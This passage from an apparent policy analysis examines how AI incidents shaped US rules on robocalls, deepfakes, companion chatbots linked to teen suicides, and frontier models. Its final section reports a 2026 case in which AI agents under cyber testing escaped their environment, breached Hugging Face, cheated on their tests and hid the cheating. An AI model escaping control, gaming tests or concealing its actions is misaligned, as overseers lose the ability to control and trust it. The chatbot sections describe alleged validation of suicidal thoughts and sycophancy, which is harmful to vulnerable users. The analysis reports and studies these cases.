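The choice of starting dates makes the FCC look a little faster than it was. Its ruling came 84 days after it opened its inquiry. The criminal ban took about nineteen months from the October 2023 cases of Berry and Mani, which have a better claim to have prompted the TAKE IT DOWN Act than the Swift images do. With these starting dates, the gap is narrower but still large.

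Legal authority explains most of the difference between the federal responses to the two incidents. Congress had given the FCC the job of interpreting the 1991 Act, so a majority of its five commissioners could apply the Act to cloned voices. No agency had comparable power over sexual deepfakes. The right to sue created in 2022 covered only real images, and Section 230 protected the platforms, so any federal remedy required new legislation. The robocall also added to the case for a Senate bill on election deepfakes, but that bill did not become law, which is consistent with this explanation.

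Authority alone does not produce a rule, though. The Federal Election Commission also had an old statute, a pending petition and the same robocall, and it took eight months to conclude that no new rule was needed. By law no party can hold more than three of its six seats, and it needs four votes to act, so a rule that divides the parties usually fails. The FCC had a Democratic majority, and no commenter disagreed on the question before it.

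Having text already drafted made less difference than Kingdon's account might suggest, since every measure here had some. Early drafting explains how the DEFIANCE Act could be introduced six days after the images appeared and pass the Senate within days of the Grok scandal. It doesn't explain why the bill is still not law after almost three years, or why Morelle's 2023 bill with the same purpose never got out of the House.

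Sympathetic victims also matter mainly where legislators have to vote. The FCC didn't need one to act on the robocall, which had no well-known victim and mostly inconvenienced a party official, whose evening it disrupted. Cruz needed hundreds of colleagues to give his bill priority over others, and Berry and Mani gave them a reason. Legislators find it much harder to be seen voting against a 14-year-old than to hesitate over protecting a billionaire singer, and only two House members voted against the bill. The later chatbot laws also benefited from having sympathetic victims. Yet the House has not voted on the DEFIANCE Act, even though Swift, Hilton, Ocasio-Cortez and many teenagers at an Illinois school have drawn sympathy to its cause.

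The remaining factor is opposition, whose effect depended on who opposed a bill and what position they held. Civil liberties groups fought the TAKE IT DOWN Act on principle and lost heavily because its chief sponsor was a Republican, several large platforms endorsed it, and the president's wife wanted it. The DEFIANCE Act should be easier to pass, since it puts no burden on platforms and some of the same groups approve of it. According to its supporters, it is stuck because the people who control the House calendar do not want a particular Democrat to get the credit. In Kingdon's terms, the Grok scandal renewed attention to the problem and the solution was already written, but the politics stream had not changed.

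## Repeated cases and named victims: chatbot-linked teen suicides

Lawmakers learned of the suicides linked to chatbots as a series of cases, while the robocall and the Swift images were single incidents. Starting in October 2024, American families sued chatbot companies over their children's deaths, and several parents later campaigned for legislation. California and New York have each passed two laws on companion chatbots, which can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. Members of Congress held a hearing and introduced several bills, but none appears to have become law.

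### Deaths and lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after developing a romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, in the first American case of this kind to draw national attention. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. He had been confiding in ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August.

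The earlier death of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died in November 2023, became public later. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis written for a hearing in the Californian legislature, identifies her and cites a news report of her family's lawsuit from September 2025. It also lists two deaths from the summer of 2025.

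| Victim and product | Death | Lawsuit became public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Peralta, 13, Character.AI | November 2023 | September 2025 | 22 months |
| Sewell Setzer III, 14, Character.AI | February 2024 | October 2024 | 8 months |
| Adam Raine, 16, ChatGPT | April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 months |
| A 17-year-old in Georgia, ChatGPT | June 2025 | November 2025 | 5 months |
| A 23-year-old in Texas, ChatGPT | July 2025 | November 2025 | 4 months |

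Apart from Setzer's, these deaths took place over 20 months, but the lawsuits about them became public within about ten weeks, between late August and early November 2025, partly because two legal groups announced the Georgia and Texas cases together on 6 November. A legislator reading the news that autumn could easily have mistaken a rise in lawsuits for a sudden rise in deaths.

### What the families allege and what is known

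The Raines allege that over several months ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from asking his family for help and gave him advice that helped him die. Peralta's family alleges that Character.AI's chatbots manipulated her emotions, isolated her and drew her into sexual conversations. Saved conversations can settle most disputes about what a chatbot wrote, but they can't show whether the teenager would have lived without the chatbot.

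No trial has answered that question in Setzer's case. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected Character.AI's defence that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, and allowed Garcia to proceed with her claim that the company had sold a defective product. But at that early stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true, and the parties later settled. In the Raine case, OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

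Counting cases doesn't show whether chatbots contributed to the deaths either. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a report by Minnesota's attorney general in which roughly half of teenagers said they used companion chatbots, and 11 per cent said they did so daily. With use this common, some teenagers who die by suicide will have been talking to a chatbot even if it played no part in their deaths. OpenAI's data suggest that about 560,000 of its weekly users may show signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure doesn't separate out those who would have been ill anyway. Psychiatrists quoted in the *Wall Street Journal* linked long chatbot use to delusions in dozens of patients but did not call it the cause.

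One part of the families' account, that chatbots tend to agree with their users, is better supported. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues found that AI-generated answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than human answers did. A single flattering exchange left people less willing to repair a quarrel and more certain that they were right. The experiment did not measure self-harm, and a quarrel is very different from a suicidal crisis. Still, the findings make the families' account more plausible than the lawsuits alone would.

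Legislators can reasonably act on less proof than a court needs, particularly if the precaution imposes little burden. But the uncertainty affects which precaution they should choose. A referral to a crisis line makes sense if the danger is that a chatbot fails to respond when a child states a plan. If the danger builds over months of agreement and dependence, a referral near the end may come too late, and the law has to address the chatbot's design. The first California law mostly relied on crisis referrals, while later laws also tried to address design.

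### Washington listens to the parents

The Raine lawsuit quickly drew federal attention. On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots that children use. Such an inquiry collects information and may lead to a report, but it creates no new rules. Five days later Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Josh Hawley, who had sponsored the DEFIANCE Act.

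Hawley then joined Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, to introduce the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. A second bill, the AI LEAD Act from Hawley and Dick Durbin, would let people sue AI developers under federal product-liability law. Neither seems to have passed. At the end of August 2026, O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, still referred to "the absence of federal action" in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (2026). Two months later, the Associated Press reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (ABC News, 2026) that Congress was doing little to regulate AI.

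Companies changed their products faster than Congress changed the law. OpenAI announced parental controls on 2 September 2025, a week after the Raines sued. On 29 October, the day after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18. Garcia had sued the company a year earlier, so the threat of legislation may have added to the pressure of litigation.

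### California passes one bill and vetoes another

State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia's lawsuit and before Adam Raine died, so the case behind it was Setzer's. The law requires companies to have a protocol that keeps companion chatbots from producing suicidal content and refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Companies must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if someone could mistake it for a person. For users they know to be minors, they must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content and send a reminder every three hours to take a break. An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

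An early version of SB 243 would have required independent audits. According to TechNet, a technology trade association, legislators removed the requirement after companies objected to the burden and to disclosing proprietary information.

AB 1064, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was more demanding than SB 243, which sets out what companies must do when a conversation goes wrong. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit exchanges. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of technology, sponsored the bill.

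The legislature passed both bills before the Senate hearing in Washington, so the parents' testimony can't have influenced those votes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025 and vetoed AB 1064, saying it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of such products. He promised to work on another bill the following year. Within a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office used the announcement to attack the company's lobbying in *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). After the veto, supporters still had a finished text and the governor's public promise, and the announcement gave them a convenient opponent.

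### From the ballot back to the legislature

Californian campaigners can bypass the legislature by putting a proposed law to voters. Common Sense Media and OpenAI drafted separate ballot measures on chatbots and children, then merged them. Common Sense Media (2026) announced the resulting Parents & Kids Safe AI Act on 9 January, which included age checks, limits on emotional manipulation, parental controls and a ban on advertising aimed at children. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* called the alliance surprising because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed Common Sense Media's bill months before.

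Other child-safety groups were unhappy with the ballot effort. In March a coalition published an open letter against OpenAI writing its own regulations, and Children Now, a Californian advocacy group, complained of many loopholes and limits on enforcement. Businesses also preferred to go through the legislature. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, praised a process that included everybody affected in its letter on the new bill, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the ballot effort.

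Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks based SB 1119, now called Adam's Law, on the measure's framework. In Kingdon's terms, the children's deaths were the problem, and legislators attached to it a solution that a company facing lawsuits over those deaths had helped write.

### Adam's Law

Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. It requires a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and to take reasonable measures against the risks it finds (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The company must determine users' ages, mainly through a signal that phones and computers will send under another California law. A company that doesn't determine ages must give every user the protections meant for children.

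By default, a child can use the chatbot for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, and push notifications are off. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging a child from confiding in an adult.

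When a company determines that a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked or connect the child directly to a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that companies would have to alert parents, but the law allows the crisis line instead. A company that learns a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of its chatbot must tell a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations, which lawsuits like the Raines' depend on, for at least three years.

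Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm, but only for breaches of certain duties, and a claim for emotional harm must involve serious distress. The law also replaces SB 243's special duties towards known minors with its own. As written, it repeals the old duties in January 2027, six months before most of the new ones begin, which may be an oversight.

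### What the companies obtained

Legislators changed the bill a good deal over the summer, strengthening it in some ways and weakening it in others. This assessment compares the final text with the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's description of the 25 June version.

| Subject | Version of 25 June | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year | First by 2029, then every two years; companies with revenue under $500 million exempt until 2032 |
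| Audit reports | Full report to the attorney general | Summary to the attorney general, who can demand the full report for cause |
| Warning parents | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm | As soon as practicable after an imminent threat, or a crisis line instead |
| Punitive damages | Available | Removed |
| Advertising during chats | Banned | Labelled advertising allowed if it fits the session and builds no profile |
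| Push notifications | Off at set hours | Off by default |
| Simulated romance | No specific ban | Banned |
| Companies that bar children | Covered in full | Exempt from most duties |

The ban on simulated romance followed requests from children's advocates, who wanted California to match a bill New York had just passed. Most of the other changes eased burdens that trade groups had complained about. The June bill banned "excessively sycophantic" responses, a term the groups called subjective. The final version bans excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", which is about as hard to measure.

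OpenAI's role is the most striking because in 2025 Chris Lehane, who led its policy work, had spoken favourably of a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and its president, Greg Brockman, had given tens of millions of dollars to a political group opposed to them. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that O'Leary then worked with the legislators who wrote SB 1119 in sometimes heated negotiations. OpenAI told the magazine that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon had been "equally involved".

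On 28 August, legislators narrowed when families could sue. That same day, OpenAI sent Newsom a letter of support, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). Altman had tried to speak to the governor that week, according to a Politico report cited in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly, and Gizmodo found it unclear whether Altman had influenced the amendments. The dates suggest that OpenAI was satisfied with the final text, but they don't show that it wrote the changes.

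A preference for particular provisions is easier to document. In its letter, OpenAI argued that memory, which carries details from one conversation into the next, helps ChatGPT notice worrying patterns and teach more effectively. The June version would have put children's accounts into a mode that deletes conversations within 48 hours unless a parent consented. The final law lets companies keep past conversations for users aged 16 and 17 and offer them memory by default if they add effective safeguards. Memory could help a company recognise a child in trouble, but it could also let a chatbot keep returning to the child's dark thoughts.

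OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, with study tools, stronger default protections and parental controls. The law will require rivals to build some of what OpenAI has already built. It also lets teenagers keep using the product, which a law closer to AB 1064 might not have done. These commercial reasons probably explain much of OpenAI's support for the bill, but the company was also facing lawsuits over several deaths and may have concluded that some regulation was right. Eight states still sued OpenAI in October, saying that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults.

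Anthropic instead negotiated an exemption, according to Forlini, because it doesn't allow users under 18. It is only a partial exemption, since a company that bars children must still determine its users' ages and publish how it does so, and it faces penalties if it fails. The exemption is easy to defend because duties to protect children make little sense for a product they can't use. But it also gives companies a reason to shut teenagers out, and Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 because he feared that result.

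### New York bans features

When New York took up the subject of AI companions again, it already had a law requiring a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and regular notices that the companion is not human. That law was in force by November 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul wrote to companies to remind them of it, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

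The 2026 law goes much further. State senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced it in January, and her office says New York's attorney general and Common Sense Media helped develop it. Its text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors, including personal opinions, flattery, unprompted questions about the user's feelings, encouragement of self-harm or secrecy, sexually explicit content, and outputs suggesting that the chatbot is human or has emotions. A chatbot may not use personal or health information from an earlier session, so New York prohibits much of the memory that OpenAI defended in California.

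A company has to check that a user is an adult before it offers any of these features. Families can't sue under the law, but the attorney general can sue for up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and the algorithms trained on it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) repeated Newsom's objection to AB 1064. The council, which represents New York employers, argued that the bill would effectively ban minors from useful tools and cover educational and research products. The objection has some merit because the text covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive answers. A teenager who asks for feedback on an essay may be asking for something very similar to a personal opinion. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told the Associated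 Press that several categories were broadly worded or undefined.

Both chambers nevertheless passed the bill unanimously in early June. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, who was then running for Congress, cited Adam Raine's death. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, said that more than 20 organisations and 300 mental health practitioners had endorsed the bill, and urged Hochul to sign it unchanged. She signed it on 28 October, during her re-election campaign.

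In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse describes New York as the latest state to adopt such rules. The number of states with a chatbot law depends on which laws count. By the end of 2025, two states, New York and California, had laws on AI companions. The total rises to five if it includes Utah's law on mental-health chatbots, Maine's requirement that businesses disclose chatbots that customers might take for people, and Illinois's restrictions on AI therapy. Totals for 2026 depend on the same choice.

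### How the cases accumulated

O'Donovan, whose 2017 research on floods DeLeo and colleagues cite, found that policy windows tend to open through accumulated experience. The experience of nearby jurisdictions can contribute too. The sequence of American cases, compared with the single Belgian death, seems to support this.

The accumulation of cases may matter less for whether a legislature acts at all than for how much it demands. When Padilla introduced SB 243 and New York's legislators passed their first law in the spring of 2025, Setzer's was still by far the best-known American death linked to a chatbot. One prominent case was apparently enough for disclosure rules and crisis protocols. The more demanding laws came after the Raine lawsuit, the cases of that autumn and a letter that 42 attorneys general sent in December 2025 to 13 companies, including Chai, whose chatbot the Belgian man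 had used.

Two other changes could explain the same pattern. Newsom had publicly committed to a new bill, and OpenAI had stopped opposing one. Either change might have been enough without further deaths, although both were probably responses to the growing number of cases.

Jurisdictions also learned from each other, as O'Donovan's finding would predict. New York's drafters built on the language of AB 1064 after Newsom vetoed it. In July 2026 the Children's Advocacy Institute, at the University of San Diego, asked California to borrow from the New York bill, and the final text of Adam's Law included a ban on simulated romance. Common Sense Media brought many of these ideas from one state to the other. In January 2026 it was promoting a ballot measure with OpenAI in California while supporting a stricter bill in New York. This resembles Kingdon's description of an entrepreneur who has a solution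 and looks for an opening to promote it.

Meanwhile, the deaths had begun to serve as an indicator as well as a set of events, consistent with DeLeo and colleagues' view that the line between the two is blurred. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed eight cases by place, date and product, alongside survey figures on teenagers' chatbot use. Readers of the list can see what seems to be a growing problem without remembering any one child. The list is a poor measure of risk because it includes only cases that families and reporters brought to light and gives no rate for all users, though a legislator probably doesn't need a rate to decide whether to hold a hearing.

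### Naming the law after Adam Raine

Many bills named after victims fail and are forgotten, though such bills have a reputation for passing easily. Kate's Law, a federal immigration bill named after a woman who was killed, passed the House in 2017 but stalled in the Senate. By contrast, New Jersey enacted Megan's Law, on notifying communities about sex offenders, about three months after the murder of seven-year-old Megan Kanka in 1994.

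There is little evidence that the name "Adam's Law" won votes for SB 1119. The Senate first passed the bill in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), and the vote was 39 to 0. The committee's detailed summary of the June version does not mention the name, so the bill's authors probably added it later. The final votes were 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. New York's bill did not carry a victim's name and passed unanimously.

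Naming a bill after a victim may matter more after the legislature has voted. Newsom had vetoed the previous year's bill, and a second veto would have meant rejecting Adam's Law while the boy's parents were publicly thanking the legislature for passing it. A picture in Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Maria Raine holding her son's photograph at an event on the day of the signing. Future legislators may also find it awkward to weaken a law named after him. These effects are plausible, but this evidence doesn't prove them.

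The name has also helped to turn an allegation into an accepted fact. Padilla's office wrote that Adam died "after coaching by ChatGPT", without saying that this was his parents' claim. Lecher wrote that Adam had received tips from ChatGPT. The saved conversations may well support both descriptions, but readers could easily take them to mean that the chatbot caused his death, which OpenAI disputes.

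The name came too late to set the law's scope. AB 1064 and the joint ballot measure were already about children, and SB 1119 followed them. The law also goes well beyond what the Raines allege, with rules on advertising, privacy and discrimination. Its risk assessments and audits resemble duties in some laws on catastrophic risk, such as SB 53. If anything narrowed the law, it was the long-standing habit of treating chatbot harm as a children's issue. DeLeo and colleagues note that how an event is framed limits the solutions people consider, and by 2026 nearly everyone involved was discussing children's safety.

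That framing leaves out some of the cases on the committee's list. The list includes a 20-year-old accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University after exchanging more than 200 messages with ChatGPT, and an 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the Canadian's account eight months earlier without alerting the police, and Adam's Law does not require such alerts. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, recommended extending the bill to users of all ages, but legislators limited most of its protections to children. For adults like the 23-year-old man who died in Texas, California still requires little more than the crisis protocol in SB 243.

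## Near misses and capability announcements: the Hugging Face breach and Claude Mythos

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. The breach injured nobody, so there were no bereaved parents to testify about it. But it resembled the danger that frontier laws address, a capable model acting outside its developer's control, much more closely than the robocall, the fake images or the suicides did.

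Policymakers in Washington had been worried about AI and hacking since April, when Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model. Like the breach, the announcement injured nobody. Any estimate of the breach's effect on policy has to exclude the effect that the Mythos announcement had already had.

### The White House after Mythos

For months before April 2026, Trump administration officials dismissed concerns about AI and national security, and their main response to the subject was to try to override state safety laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a change of attitude to the announcement of Mythos and its "unprecedented cyber capabilities". Senior officials began to talk about balancing innovation with safety, and considered mandatory licensing before release, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. An executive order then called for a voluntary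 programme, headed by the National Security Agency (NSA), to test how well frontier models could carry out cyberattacks.

On 12 June the administration went further and used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. In practice, this meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, leaves open whether the order was wise, since people disagree about how serious the vulnerability that prompted it was. He complains that events seemed to catch the government by surprise, and that it had to improvise with powers that Congress never designed for AI and that gave the company no due process.

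The change was uneven. Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department imposed the controls, had not publicly softened his scepticism about AI safety. Bullock infers the effect of Mythos largely from the order of events, so other pressures on the White House may have contributed to the change.

The evidence is more direct for Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a federal AI bill that overrode state laws. Trahan eventually agreed, and she wrote that the announcement of Mythos had motivated her. In Kingdon's terms, Obernolte already had a solution, and Mythos helped to supply the politics. They released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June (Grande, 2026, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Roll Call noted that the president had signed the executive order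 days earlier. The draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and barred states from regulating AI development for three years.

### Can an announcement be a focusing event?

Mythos easily meets some of Birkland's criteria. The news was sudden and rare, since few product announcements change an administration's policy. It revealed possible future harm to a community of interest, in this case anyone who depends on software. It is less clear whether officials and the public learned of it at virtually the same time, because a company can brief officials before an announcement.

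The planning also disqualifies the Mythos announcement as a focusing event, because Birkland excludes events that the main actors plan to their own advantage. Anthropic chose when to announce Mythos and how to describe it, and a reputation for building the most capable models is commercially valuable. The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths raised a similar difficulty, but each arose from a death that neither the company nor the family had planned.

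Schiff's looser definition covers technical advances, so it would include Mythos. But Kingdon's term "indicator" probably describes it best, because capability tests are measurements and officials saw one result reach a level they could no longer ignore. The capability was real whether or not Anthropic stood to gain from publicising it.

Calling Mythos an indicator also helps explain why officials mostly responded by asking for more measurement. They had no damage to compensate and no victim to name a law after.

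### Two bills on 23 July

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company calling this "an unprecedented cyber incident". Two days later, members of the House introduced two bills on catastrophic risk.

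The breach fits Birkland's definition much better than Mythos does. It was sudden and apparently the first of its kind, and it showed that greater harm was possible. The companies controlled how they disclosed the breach, but neither had planned it.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to restrict or shut down their models, and report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown or a milder measure. A company could ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

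Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would place more duties on larger developers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department and publish an account of each new model's capabilities and risks. Larger developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The largest, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed outside organisation to continuously assess whether they were controlling catastrophic risk.

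The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

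The White House's first response was mild. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the breach was exactly why the government needed to test powerful models before release. Shortly before OpenAI's disclosure, he had proposed giving that job to the NSA.

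### What the breach caused and what it hurried

The breach may not have produced both bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as posted on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI named its models, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* also points out. Yet Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a press report that Lieu reposted, states that he and Moran acted "in light of" OpenAI's admission.

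The Kill Switch Act's wording also suggests that it was drafted before the breach. The bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberately provoking a system to find its flaws), and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models left their controlled environment, but a drafter who had this breach in mind is unlikely to have left the point open. A U.S. Senate bill from 2025 had already defined a "loss-of-control scenario", the Act's broadest trigger.

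*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reads as if the sponsors had updated an earlier draft. The announcement claims the bill addresses the problems behind the breach and the order against Fable 5. Further down, a supporter praises Lieu and Moran for confronting the matter "before a crisis forces the question".

The FRONTIER Act has a longer history, since it revises the commerce provisions of the June draft. *What They're Saying*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes seven weeks of work on comments from outside groups and quotes a supporter who denied that it was "a panic bill scribbled over a weekend". The file name of the sponsors' summary includes the date 21 July, the day of OpenAI's admission. Of the six sponsors quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026),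 from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, only Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, refers directly to the breach.

Some changes between the June draft and the July bill may be reactions to it, but the drafters could also have copied them from state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June draft did not list a model's deception of its developer among reportable incidents. The July bill does, and it shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. California's SB 53 already covered deception, and New York's RAISE Act already had the 72-hour deadline.

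Bullock's detailed account of the June draft does not mention an emergency power. The July bill includes one and makes it the only way any federal official may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would make it much harder to improvise another order like the one against Fable 5. If any recent event shaped the FRONTIER Act's text, it was probably that order.

So the breach had little or no influence on what the two bills required. It may have hurried their introduction by a few days, though members of Congress often introduce bills just before the August recess. Its clearest effect was on how the bills were received. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the breach spurred lawmakers who were "already on edge" about hacking to demand stricter reporting and mandatory testing. Lieu and Moran could now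 illustrate a rather abstract proposal with a widely reported incident. In an interview on 6 August, Lieu cited further hacks by AI agents as a reason to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

The New Hampshire robocall had a similar effect on the FCC's ruling, but the FCC could act alone, while Lieu and Trahan needed both chambers of Congress and the president to enact legislation.

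The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the less dramatic of the two bills, would better cover a repeat of the breach. It makes loss of control of a model reportable even if it does no damage, and has no general exception for testing. But it does not define loss of control, so a company could still dispute whether an escape from a test environment counts.

### The Senate in September

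Hawley, who had held the hearing with the parents a year earlier, opened an investigation of OpenAI on 10 September, seven weeks after its admission. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he sent Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October. He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not taken more drastic action once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue, and complained of redactions in the company's report. On the same day Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had investigated extensively and published what it had learned.

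The inquiry is more plausibly an effect of the breach than either House bill, because without the breach Hawley would have had nothing to investigate. But the delay suggests that the breach alone did not prompt it. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that lawmakers also seemed to be responding to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic that week, saying that it and OpenAI cared more about beating rivals than about safety. Hawley's letter also mentioned three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. OpenAI's report, the resignation and the researchers' estimate all reached Washington within about two weeks.

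Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, then announced a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, prepared an AI kill switch bill, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on it or competing bills. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted 11 AI bills that had cleared committee in the House over the summer, none of which had reached the floor by mid-September. Congress had many proposals by then, but Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found little agreement on which to adopt.

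Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. Altman declined an invitation to testify, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified that about 700 agents took part in the breach. He described the breach as an offshoot of a more ambitious effort by the agents to cheat on their tests and hide the cheating. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, told the senators, "These are our warning shots."

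Hawley wanted AI companies to pay for any damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing negligence and product-liability law might cover such cases, but only after much confusing litigation. Criminal law fits worse because it usually requires proof that a person intended the act. Ohm asked Congress to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when AI agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The day before the hearing, a campaign group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had begun to test existing law by suing OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked for an injunction instead of damages. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

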